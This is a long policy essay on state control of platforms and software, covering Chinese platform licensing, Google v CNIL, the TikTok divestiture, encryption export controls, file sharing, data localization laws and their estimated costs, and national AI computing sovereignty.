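### Licensed platforms in China

China makes companies responsible for their users' posts as a condition of doing business, whereas France had to sue Yahoo after the fact. Under rules the State Council issued in 2000, a commercial website needs a licence. It must remove banned material when it finds it, report it to the authorities and keep user records for 60 days. The banned categories include rumours and material that disturbs social order. Because these categories are vague and a company risks losing its licence, it has good reason to delete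 more than officials would ask it to.

In April 2018, Chinese regulators ordered ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, to shut its joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi permanently because of vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to increase the company's staff of censors from 6,000 to 10,000, at its own expense.

Users do get around the censors, for example by writing "cabbage" when they mean democracy, as Gannon notes. But he also quotes Goldsmith and Wu's answer that such controls can put a democratic movement "at a major competitive disadvantage" without ending all discussion. It is hard to organise a protest using a code word that most readers take literally.

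Platform liability is probably the strongest of these controls, because the platform sees everything its users post in public and does nearly all its business in the country. Apple could in principle give up China at a great financial loss, but a Chinese platform with Chinese users has no other market.

### How far one state's order can reach

A French regulator refused Google's offer to filter by country, fifteen years after a French judge had wanted another American company to do so despite its objections. EU law gives people a right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for their name. In May 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google to apply these removals to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google applied them only to its versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address was in the requester's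 home country, whichever version they used. The CNIL fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court found that EU law did not oblige Google to remove the links worldwide. Google had to remove them from the versions of its search engine for all member states, and to prevent or at least seriously discourage people searching from the EU from reaching them some other way. The judges noted that many countries outside the EU don't recognise the right to have links removed, or treat it differently, and that the balance between privacy and freedom of information varies around the world.

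People often cite the ruling as a limit on European power abroad, but that limit is fairly weak. The judges thought EU lawmakers could impose a worldwide duty but had not done so. They also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case, after weighing privacy against freedom of information. European lawmakers or regulators could therefore change the limit without any other country's agreement.

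Geolocation made this compromise possible. Unlike CompuServe in 1995, Google can show a Parisian and a New Yorker different results for the same name, so the court could protect the right in Europe without deciding what Americans may read. Someone in Paris who disguises their location may still see the links, but the court asked Google only to seriously discourage such access.

### TikTok

The American law on TikTok went further than the French and German orders, because it aimed to change who owned a platform. Members of Congress feared that China could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or alter what they saw. The law, which President Biden signed in April 2024, prohibited app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. Apple, Google and the hosting companies could be fined for each user they continued to serve, but users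 themselves faced no penalty.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok was unavailable in the United States for less than a day, and Apple and Google kept it out of their American stores for almost a month. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that the last pause, of 120 days, was due to end on 23 January 2026.

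ByteDance closed a deal the day before. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together hold 45 percent of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance's remaining 19.9 percent stake, reported in SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), is just under the law's 20 percent threshold for foreign control. The new company moderates content, but ByteDance transferred only parts of the American business, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026).

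The United States had the power to remove TikTok, since nearly every American phone gets its software from one of two companies. Using that power was harder because about 200 million Americans used the app. The president let the original deadline pass by a year rather than cut off their access. China also had some leverage because it had placed recommendation algorithms under export controls in 2020, and Lawler (2026) reports that both governments approved the deal.

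The law clearly changed the ownership, but it is uncertain whether the deal removes the security risk that Congress wanted the change to address. That depends on who really controls the recommendation system and the data, which a list of shareholders doesn't show.

### What the companies had to lose

Goldsmith's column on the Yahoo ruling predicted most of this, including the turn to financial intermediaries when a company has no local presence. Yahoo, Apple and Google changed what they offered, but the Sealand hosts and the offshore casinos did not have to, so governments could make progress against them only through the companies that connected them to customers. When nobody needs such a company, as with much file sharing, pressure on intermediaries mostly fails.

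A firm's size matters less than what it stands to lose. PokerStars was a very large business but held out for more than four years, while PartyGaming, which had public shareholders to answer to, gave in almost immediately. A leading AI company that sells access to a hosted model is likewise an easy target because it has offices, staff, bank accounts and paying customers. Anthropic withdrew two models after a single American order in June 2026. A small foreign company that offers an open-weight model is more like an offshore casino, and the state may have to go after its cloud provider or its payments instead.

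These cases can't show how often governments succeed, because they aren't a random sample. Yahoo's case is famous because the company fought in court, and WikiLeaks's because its treatment shocked people. When a company quietly deletes a page after a call from a ministry, scholars have no judgment to read, so the famous cases may make states look weaker than they are. A small foreign site that throws away a regulator's letter leaves no record either, and omitting such cases may make states look stronger. Calculating a success rate would require a full list of demands, including those that companies ignored. Some large companies publish counts of the government requests they receive, but the offshore firms most likely to refuse generally don't.

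## Cases in which copying weakened state control: encryption software and file sharing

Offshore casinos still needed banks and internet providers, but a program that runs on the user's own computer may need neither once the user has a copy. Encryption software has been the longest test of whether a state can control such a program. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The United States tried for decades to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, mainly because its National Security Agency (NSA) listens to foreign communications.

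### The export rules

After the Second World War, almost the only buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armies, so the State Department controlled it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that each export needed its own licence, which had to name the final customer. This rule suited software companies poorly because they sold through resellers and often didn't know who the final customer was.

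In 1992 the NSA agreed to speed up approval of certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the US government's standard, would have taken 65,000 times as long.

By then Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) note in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that people had uploaded PGP only to American sites, but foreigners soon had it too. US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and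 the government did not try to stop it. The government also let anyone export a cryptography textbook by Bruce Schneier on paper, but not on a floppy disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this distinction in court in February 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow had co-founded. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, with Fletcher (1999) writing the main opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing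 left to decide. The case therefore left no binding precedent on whether code is speech, and the same question arises with AI model weights.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery". This was a revised form of key escrow, a 1993 plan under which federal agencies would hold a spare key to every device and release it to police with a court order. In 1998 the department eased the 56-bit rules further and retreated from the key-recovery requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and programmers could post open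 source code online if they notified the department.

Some controls remained, particularly on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for large communications networks. A year later, eWEEK's *Crypto Headache* (2001) reported that some American companies still had trouble getting approval.

### Why the government gave way

Historians disagree about the cause. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from the dispute, including the NSA's former general counsel and the co-chair of Clinton's encryption committee, and concluded that industry pressure was decisive. Microsoft and the encryption firm RSA had argued that foreigners would not buy products that the US government could unlock. Only one interviewee, the NSA's Richard George, thought industry had little influence, and he mostly credited the courts and public anger over privacy. However,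 these are memories of events more than twenty years earlier, which makes them fairly weak evidence. They also concern the end of key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin place around 1997, while the export rules lasted more than two years longer.

The industry's argument may have worked without being entirely correct. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former counsel, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it. A 1998 forecast cited by Kehl and colleagues put the losses from export controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody could estimate them well.

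Foreign suppliers made the argument believable. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. By 1999 an industry-sponsored study had found 805 foreign products from 35 countries. These counts don't show how good the products were or how many people used them. A presidential advisory committee provided better evidence in 1998, when it found that American firms were arranging for foreign partners to add strong encryption to American software. This meant the rule was sending business abroad without keeping the encryption from anyone.

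Copies of PGP contributed much less directly, because most people found the program too hard to use. Baker said the NSA would gladly have let amateurs write encryption software as long as no company making more than $10 million a year did so, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Diffie and Landau give more weight to open-source software in general. Foreign programmers could take an American operating system without encryption and add their own, and the government had no manufacturer to hold responsible.

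The courts' effect is harder to judge. Clinton's committee co-chair said that policy papers on key escrow never mentioned the lawsuits. But Vermeer credits legislation and free-speech cases with weakening the government's ability to enforce the export controls, and Diffie and Landau think officials feared a defeat in the Supreme Court. The 2000 rules also gave programmers most of what Bernstein had wanted, probably not by coincidence. Congress probably affected the timing. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees when the administration announced in September 1999 that it would make similar changes itself.

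Kehl and colleagues credit a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts. They wrote for an advocacy organisation during a later dispute over encryption, so they had some reason to favour a history in which campaigning works. But Baker's account partly supports theirs. He thought privacy groups had little chance alone but usually won when Silicon Valley joined them.

It is also unclear how badly the security agencies lost. Chalmers quotes the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, as saying that the national security establishment "created the first draft" of the new policy. Officials sometimes claim credit for decisions forced on them, but the armed forces did want to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption, and the remaining controls covered the foreign networks that mattered most to the NSA.

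Commercial pressure seems to have been the main reason the government retreated, and that pressure grew as foreign products improved. The courts and Congress influenced when and how the government retreated. PGP showed that the rules could not stop a determined user, but officials had known that for years and kept the rules anyway.

### Napster and its successors

Napster, which Shawn Fanning launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. Each user's program sent a list of the songs on that computer to an index on the company's servers. When someone searched for a song, the servers found another user who had it, and the two computers exchanged the file directly. By February 2001 the service had about 26 million users.

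That month a federal appeals court ruled that Napster was probably liable for its users' copyright infringement, because it knew about the infringement and could remove songs from its index. The case then returned to Judge Patel, who had also ruled for Bernstein. Napster went offline in July to improve its filter and said it now blocked more than 99 percent of infringing files. Patel set a much stricter standard than the French court had applied to Yahoo. She told Napster to stay offline until it could block every infringing file, and its free service never returned.

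Its successors were designed to work without an index run by a company. On Gnutella, released in 2000, each computer passed a search to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Grokster and Kazaa used software that temporarily turned some users' computers into small indexes. BitTorrent divided a file into pieces that users could collect from many computers at once. It first relied on servers that listed who had the pieces, but later versions could also spread that job among the users.

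Removing the index protected Grokster in the lower courts, which found that the company could not control what its users did. But in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. The evidence included Grokster's efforts to attract former Napster users and its failure to develop a filter. The ruling let copyright owners sue a program's distributor even if it no longer controlled the copies. Grokster closed within months, and a court shut down LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, in October 2010.

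These closures probably had some effect. Surveys by the market research firm NPD found that 16 percent of American internet users downloaded music through file-sharing programs in late 2007 and 9 percent in late 2010, just after LimeWire closed. But other things changed in those three years, and some LimeWire users switched to a similar program called FrostWire.

A study of British website blocking shows more clearly how much the effect of a block depends on the available substitutes. The economists Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang compared people who had used blocked piracy sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. When British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites or got around the block, and their use of legal services did not rise. When the providers blocked 19 sites in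 2013, affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by about a tenth.

Legal services also made piracy less attractive. Spotify, which offered millions of songs for a monthly fee or with advertising, was easier to use than most pirate programs. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that it reduced both piracy and paid downloads, with roughly no net effect on the industry's revenue in Spotify's early years. American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, according to the industry's trade association, then rose to $17.7 billion in 2024, mostly from streaming. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 figure is still far below the 1999 peak. Economists disagree about how much of the original fall piracy caused.

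### Can a state control software?

These cases show that states can't control a program that a few determined people want and can run without help, but states have much more control over the software most people use. Diffie and Landau opposed the encryption controls but think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Even in 2000, the privacy group EPIC called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption.

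The export controls on encryption worked largely by affecting what companies built. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing a second version with stronger encryption for Americans was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version to everyone, so the export rules limited encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

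This delay did lasting harm. Vermeer concludes that the rules probably did limit the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who may have worried the security agencies most, could still get it. The rules also led engineers to include weak "export-grade" options in technical standards. Some stayed in use long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use them.

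### The British order to Apple

Once strong encryption was legal to export, governments put more pressure on the companies that built it into their products. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock a terrorist's iPhone, but dropped the case after reportedly unlocking it with a third party's help.

In January 2025 Britain's Home Office made a broader demand, secretly giving Apple a technical capability notice, which is an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly reports that, according to a court document based on "assumed facts", the order covered all data that users store on iCloud. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they store on iCloud even if it receives a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

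American officials objected, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Home Office reportedly issued a new order in September that covered only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

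On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to confirm for almost two years. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn on the feature as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

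So far, the order has changed what ordinary British iPhone owners can use, but it has not banned any encryption program. Someone in Britain can still encrypt a file with other software before uploading it, but most people won't. The government has not shown that it can make Apple weaken its product worldwide, and American opposition seems to have been one reason.

### What copying changes

The four conditions for enforcement help explain why Yahoo and Apple were easier to control than PGP or BitTorrent. The American government could reach Zimmermann, just as France could reach Yahoo through its local business. But Yahoo's auctions were on its own servers, so the company could remove them for everyone, while imprisoning Zimmermann would not have removed the existing copies of PGP. Reach is therefore most useful when users still need the person or company that the state can punish.

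Copying also makes it easier to replace a product that a state restricts. A copy of PGP worked as well as the original, and a foreign programmer could improve it. File sharing was somewhat more vulnerable because a file-sharing program is of little use without other people who share files. When a court closed a popular network, its users had to find one another again somewhere else.

PGP did not require an account, so nobody had a list of its users. File sharers were easier to find because their computers revealed their IP addresses to one another. American record companies used these addresses to sue or threaten more than 30,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but they had to pursue each person separately, and millions of others kept sharing files. Apple, by contrast, can withdraw a feature from one country's customers because it knows where their accounts are registered.

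Leakage mattered less to the NSA than to the police. The NSA could still conduct mass surveillance if a few thousand people used PGP, and it might even have benefited, because, as Diffie and Landau point out, an encrypted message attracts attention when encryption is rare. But if police wanted to read a particular criminal's messages, that person needed only one copy of PGP to defeat the policy.

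## Surveys and cost estimates of rules that keep data and AI infrastructure at home

If a company stores a suspect's messages in readable form, police can read them without breaking encryption, but the company may store them in another country. Data localization laws are meant to keep such data at home. Governments also use these laws to protect data from foreign spies and to win business for local firms. Governments are now applying the same idea to the data centres that run AI models.

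### What the laws require

Russia's law, in force since September 2015, required companies to record Russians' personal data in a database in Russia before sending a copy abroad. LinkedIn, which had about six million Russian members, did not move its data, and Russian internet providers blocked it in November 2016 after a Moscow court upheld an order to block it. Facebook and Twitter didn't comply either, but a court only fined them about $63,000 each in 2020, and Russia did not block them until it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia could probably make an example of LinkedIn at little risk because few Russians depended on it. For several years, the law was more useful for punishing a chosen company than for bringing data into Russia.

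India's central bank went further in 2018, when it told payment companies to store data on Indian transactions only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within a day. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard, which had much more to lose in India than LinkedIn had in Russia, from taking on new Indian customers. It lifted the ban almost a year later, once it was satisfied that Mastercard complied.

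China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and "important data" in China and to pass a security assessment before sending such data abroad. Both quoted terms are as vague as China's categories of banned posts, so companies again have a reason to be cautious. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to a state-owned company's data centres in China. In 2024 China exempted many routine transfers from the assessment.

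The European Union has no general rule that personal data must stay in Europe, but it sets conditions for sending it elsewhere. Transfers are easiest for companies when the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. After Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook exposed his data to American surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision on the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts that promised to protect it, but after the second ruling they had to check whether American law prevented recipients from keeping those promises. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transfers under such contracts.

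A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed to the Court of Justice. At the start of 2026 the appeal was pending and the framework was still in force, so companies could send data to certified American firms but did not know for how long. A company can avoid this uncertainty by keeping its data in Europe. For this reason, ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (2021) calls the EU's data protection law a potential "de facto" localization system. ITIF is an American think tank that campaigns against localization.

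The United States opposed such restrictions for years, then introduced some of its own. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies and people they control. For example, data brokers can't sell these buyers genomic data on more than 100 Americans or precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. Companies don't have to store the data in the United States and can still send it to most of the world, so the rule works more like an export control than a localization law.

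### How many laws there are

ITIF counted 67 localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. Its counts include rules that never mention local storage but make transfers so difficult that companies store data locally anyway. *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*, an OECD paper, counts only explicit requirements and found 100 in 40 countries by early 2023. The OECD figure is lower because its definition is narrower, not because countries repealed their laws. According to a Hinrich Foundation summary, four of the 100 measures were drafts and nearly half appeared after 2015.

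*Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) is the broadest recent count, covering 146 countries as of 2023. It lists 106 requirements to process data locally, 44 to store a copy locally and 18 to use or build local infrastructure, as well as 141 sets of conditions on transfers, many of them similar to the EU's. Only 15 countries did not regulate transfers. China had the most restrictions, with 18, followed by Indonesia with 11.

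All these counts give a narrow rule on company accounts the same weight as a ban on exporting any health data. A country that puts ten requirements in one law may also appear less restrictive than a country that passes ten laws. The counts are therefore better evidence of the trend than of how much data the laws affect. Ferracane and colleagues found a marked increase since 2010. The OECD found that more than two-thirds of explicit measures combine local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad, which suggests that the laws are often strict.

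Most of this research concerns personal data or particular sectors such as banking. In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) identified 124 more measures that affect other kinds of data, and judged more than half of them likely to hinder trade. These measures could matter for AI because developers also train models on maps, machine readings and scientific records.

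### What the laws cost

The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) uses a model of the world economy to compare possible rules. The economists first surveyed businesses, which on average expected a local storage requirement to raise their data management costs by 16 percent, and by around 55 percent if the government also banned transfers. The economists then used trade statistics to estimate how much stricter digital rules raise the cost of exporting. They put both results into the model, which traces how higher costs in one industry affect its customers and trading partners.

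In the model, banning data transfers reduces GDP much more than requiring a local copy does. If every country required local storage but let copies leave, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1 percent. If every country also banned transfers in finance, telecommunications and computer services, it would fall by 0.5 percent. A complete halt to cross-border data flows would reduce GDP by 4.5 percent and exports by 8.5 percent. Removing existing localization rules would raise world GDP by only 0.18 percent, although low-income countries would gain more than 1 percent.

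The business survey is the weakest part of this estimate. Only 85 firms completed it, and around 30 percent of them didn't know what localization would cost. The economists also used the survey to estimate how much more customers buy when they trust a company with their data. In the model, abolishing all transfer rules reduces world GDP by nearly 1 percent because the loss of trust outweighs the savings. A few dozen firms' guesses about their own customers are weak evidence for that result. The OECD and WTO present the scenarios as a way to compare policies, not as a measurement of today's laws, and they are more convincing as comparisons.

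ITIF built an index of how restrictive data rules were in 28 OECD countries, then used a regression to estimate how changes in the index related to the performance of industries that depend heavily on data. A one-point increase in the index was associated with a 7 percent fall in traded output over five years, a 2.9 percent fall in productivity and a 1.5 percent rise in prices.

These effects are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones in the OECD and WTO model, because the two studies measure different things. Gross output counts goods and services that firms sell to one another as well as final products, so a 7 percent fall in gross output does not mean a 7 percent fall in GDP. ITIF also derived the index from OECD data on general market regulation instead of measuring data laws directly. Countries that restricted data may have restricted other business at the same time, so the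 estimated effect of data rules could include harm from those other restrictions.

ITIF then applied the result to China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, whose economies differ considerably from those of the OECD members it had studied. It reports that the index rose by one point in both Indonesia and South Africa, but it puts their output losses at 7.8 and 9.1 percent, which don't match its own rate of about 7 percent per point. The country figures are best treated as rough illustrations.

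Neither study tests whether the rules bring computing equipment into a country. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracks data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time, 71 of the countries adopted data transfer rules at least as strict as the EU's. They did so in different years, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta could compare each one with countries that had not yet tightened their rules or never did.

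Across all countries, the increase in openings was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But in countries whose industries mostly sell to consumers, and so handle a lot of personal data, about 1.3 more data centres opened each year after the rules tightened, an increase of a third. Countries whose industries mostly supply other businesses showed no clear change.

A general building boom could have produced the same pattern, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta also looked at cryptocurrency-mining data centres, which handle no personal data. Openings of mining centres did not rise, which makes a boom a less likely explanation. The result is still somewhat fragile, because it loses statistical significance after a correction for testing several groups of countries, unless the analysis also limits the influence of a few extreme years. The study is decent evidence that strict rules can attract data centres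 to countries with many consumers, but there is little sign that they do so in poorer countries.

Total computing may fall even where local construction rises, because firms that have to use more expensive local facilities can afford less computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also counted buildings regardless of who owned them, and Amazon or Microsoft may well have built many of the new ones.

### Why location doesn't settle control

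In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The emails were there because Microsoft stored them near the country customers named when they signed up, without checking whether the answer was true.

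The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving America. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016 because the law did not clearly apply to data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but dismissed it as moot after Congress changed the law the next month.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data that it possesses or controls, wherever it stores the data. Investigators still need a warrant to get the content of emails. The provider can ask a judge to cancel the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Customers elsewhere have less protection, and American law may require a provider in the EU to disclose data that European law forbids it to disclose.

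A localization law lets the host country's police enter a data centre, but if the owner is American, American courts can still give it orders. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. The director could not, but said such a transfer had never happened.

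In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, Geist (2026) argues that the CLOUD Act has driven many countries to adopt the rules that Washington now complains about. The US government's 2026 report on trade barriers lists cloud and data rules in more than 30 countries but never mentions the act. It treats Canada's plan to keep government data away from providers subject to foreign access laws as a barrier, alongside China's ban on foreign firms providing cloud services directly. The causes are probably more mixed than Geist suggests, since Russia and China had their own reasons for keeping data at home and passed their laws before the CLOUD Act. His explanation fits Canada better. Alberta, for example, has sought computing services from Canadian-owned companies and explicitly excluded providers subject to the act.

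American pressure can also loosen such rules. El Salvador used to require companies to store credit histories on site, but after trade talks with the United States it allowed them to use cloud storage.

A foreign provider can cut off a customer's service as well as disclose its data. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services, even though the refinery and its staff were in India and India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying it had lost access to its own data, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

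AI can also make it less useful to keep a dataset at home, because others may be able to infer its contents from other data. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official timings had never left protected government networks, but the company worked them out from the movements of its users' vehicles.

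### Who has AI computing power

Governments that want sovereign AI face the same gap between where infrastructure is located and who controls it, and AI involves more foreign suppliers. Researchers at the University of Oxford, including Lehdonvirta, reported in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialized for AI. American companies operated 87 of the AI computing hubs they counted, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. A country could therefore host a hub run by a foreign company using chips from a foreign supplier.

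The research group Epoch AI compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Company-owned machines provided 80 percent of that performance, up from 40 percent in 2019.

Both inventories are incomplete. The Oxford researchers looked at major cloud companies, so they missed machines that governments and AI developers keep for themselves. Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and Chinese companies may disclose less than American ones. More complete data would change the percentages, but probably not the conclusion that most countries rent AI computing from foreign companies.

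Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, that almost no country could own the whole AI supply chain, in which they include minerals, energy, chips, networks, data centres, data, models, applications, skilled people and institutions. They rate the United States as a leader in everything except physical inputs such as minerals, and EU members as leaders in everything except computing hardware. They rate China as a leader in every category, but this doesn't make it self-sufficient, and its high rating for hardware rests on chip design.

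Tanner and colleagues propose an alternative they call "managed interdependence". A government would list its foreign dependencies, decide which ones it could realistically reduce, and find more than one supplier for the rest. It would also insist on technical standards that let it move its work between providers. They warn that a government that tries to do everything may end up with expensive data centres that nobody wants to use.

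Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings and would benefit if governments kept buying from foreign suppliers. The report discloses the donations and says they did not influence its findings. Its central claim is hard to dispute, since even the United States depends on TSMC. How much dependence a country should accept is a more open question, so the donors' interests are a better reason for caution there.

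### The EU's proposal

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the Commission was responding partly to a fall in European companies' share of the European cloud market, from about 29 percent in 2017 to around 15 percent in 2022. The Act also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

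The proposal sets four levels of protection for cloud services that governments buy. Nearly every provider that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1, which requires keeping infrastructure and customer data in the EU. For more sensitive work, such as policing or energy supply, governments would assess the risks and could demand a higher level.

At level 2, the staff who run the service must also be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must take measures to prevent foreign access to customer data and to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. An American company may find this very hard, because separating its European business from its headquarters doesn't exempt the company from American law.

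Level 3 deals with the problem more directly by requiring European ownership and control. The Commission could exempt companies from certain countries, but only if those countries cannot force providers to disrupt their services. Level 4 allows no exemptions and also requires the provider to show that nobody outside the EU controls its software.

France already has a similar system, SecNumCloud, which requires providers of certain sensitive government services to be at least 61 percent EU-owned, according to Geist. In December 2025, S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained SecNumCloud certification for a cloud service that runs on Google's software. French ownership makes it harder for an American court to demand the data, but S3NS still needs Google's updates, which the US government could tell Google to stop supplying. The proposed level 4 is meant to remove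 this kind of dependence, but few services are likely to reach it soon.

According to Inside Global Tech's description, none of the four levels requires European chips. Public buyers would have to give some credit to bids that use European technology, including hardware, but the maximum suggested in the proposal's explanatory text is 15 points out of 120. That might decide a close contest, though it is unlikely to create a European rival to Nvidia.

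The Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support it, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Irion and Warso (2026) make the opposite complaint in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, that it is "likely to preserve the status quo". They object, among other things, that the proposal presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as a matter of information security. The law's effect will depend largely on how often governments demand levels 3 and 4. If most contracts need only level 1, American companies that already have European data centres could keep most of the business.

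### The case for partial sovereignty

A government can want more control without wanting to make everything itself. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests defining the goal as "AI agency", the ability to make choices that serve the national interest. A country might buy access to the best foreign models while keeping a less capable one to run at home if it loses that access.

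The US action against Anthropic's models that month made this idea more appealing. According to the memo, people abroad mostly saw it as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" and paid less attention to the models' possible dangers. A domestic backup would not match the best American models, but it may be good enough for tasks such as sorting a tax office's letters.

Countries can also protect themselves by having something that suppliers want, such as cheap energy, critical minerals or a large market. According to the memo, this leverage may work only once, because suppliers will look for alternatives after a country uses it. Small countries with little to offer would have to rely on promises, and the memo notes that many governments don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

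Partial sovereignty still takes money and skilled staff. Expensive chips give a government little extra control if it can't afford engineers to run them. Japan has set aside ¥72.5 billion to help domestic companies buy AI chips and build infrastructure, according to Geist. The Stanford memo finds that many other national plans lack clear funding or technical expertise.

### A national data centre, part by part

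Suppose Chile's government pays for an AI data centre near Santiago, fills it with Nvidia chips and hires an American cloud company to run it. Public agencies can use a Chinese open-weight model hosted there. Officials might call this sovereign AI because the building, the data and the copy of the model are all in Chile.

| Part | State with the most power over it | What that state could do | What Chile would still have |
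|---|---|---|---|
| Building and electricity | Chile | Close the site or cut its power | Everything, unless it chose to act |
| Cloud operation | United States | Order the operator to stop serving Chile or to produce data it controls | The building, the chips and any data and weights it had copied elsewhere |
| Chips | United States | Stop new sales, repairs and software updates | The installed chips, until they failed or became outdated |
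| Model weights | China | Stop the developer from releasing new versions | The version it had already downloaded |

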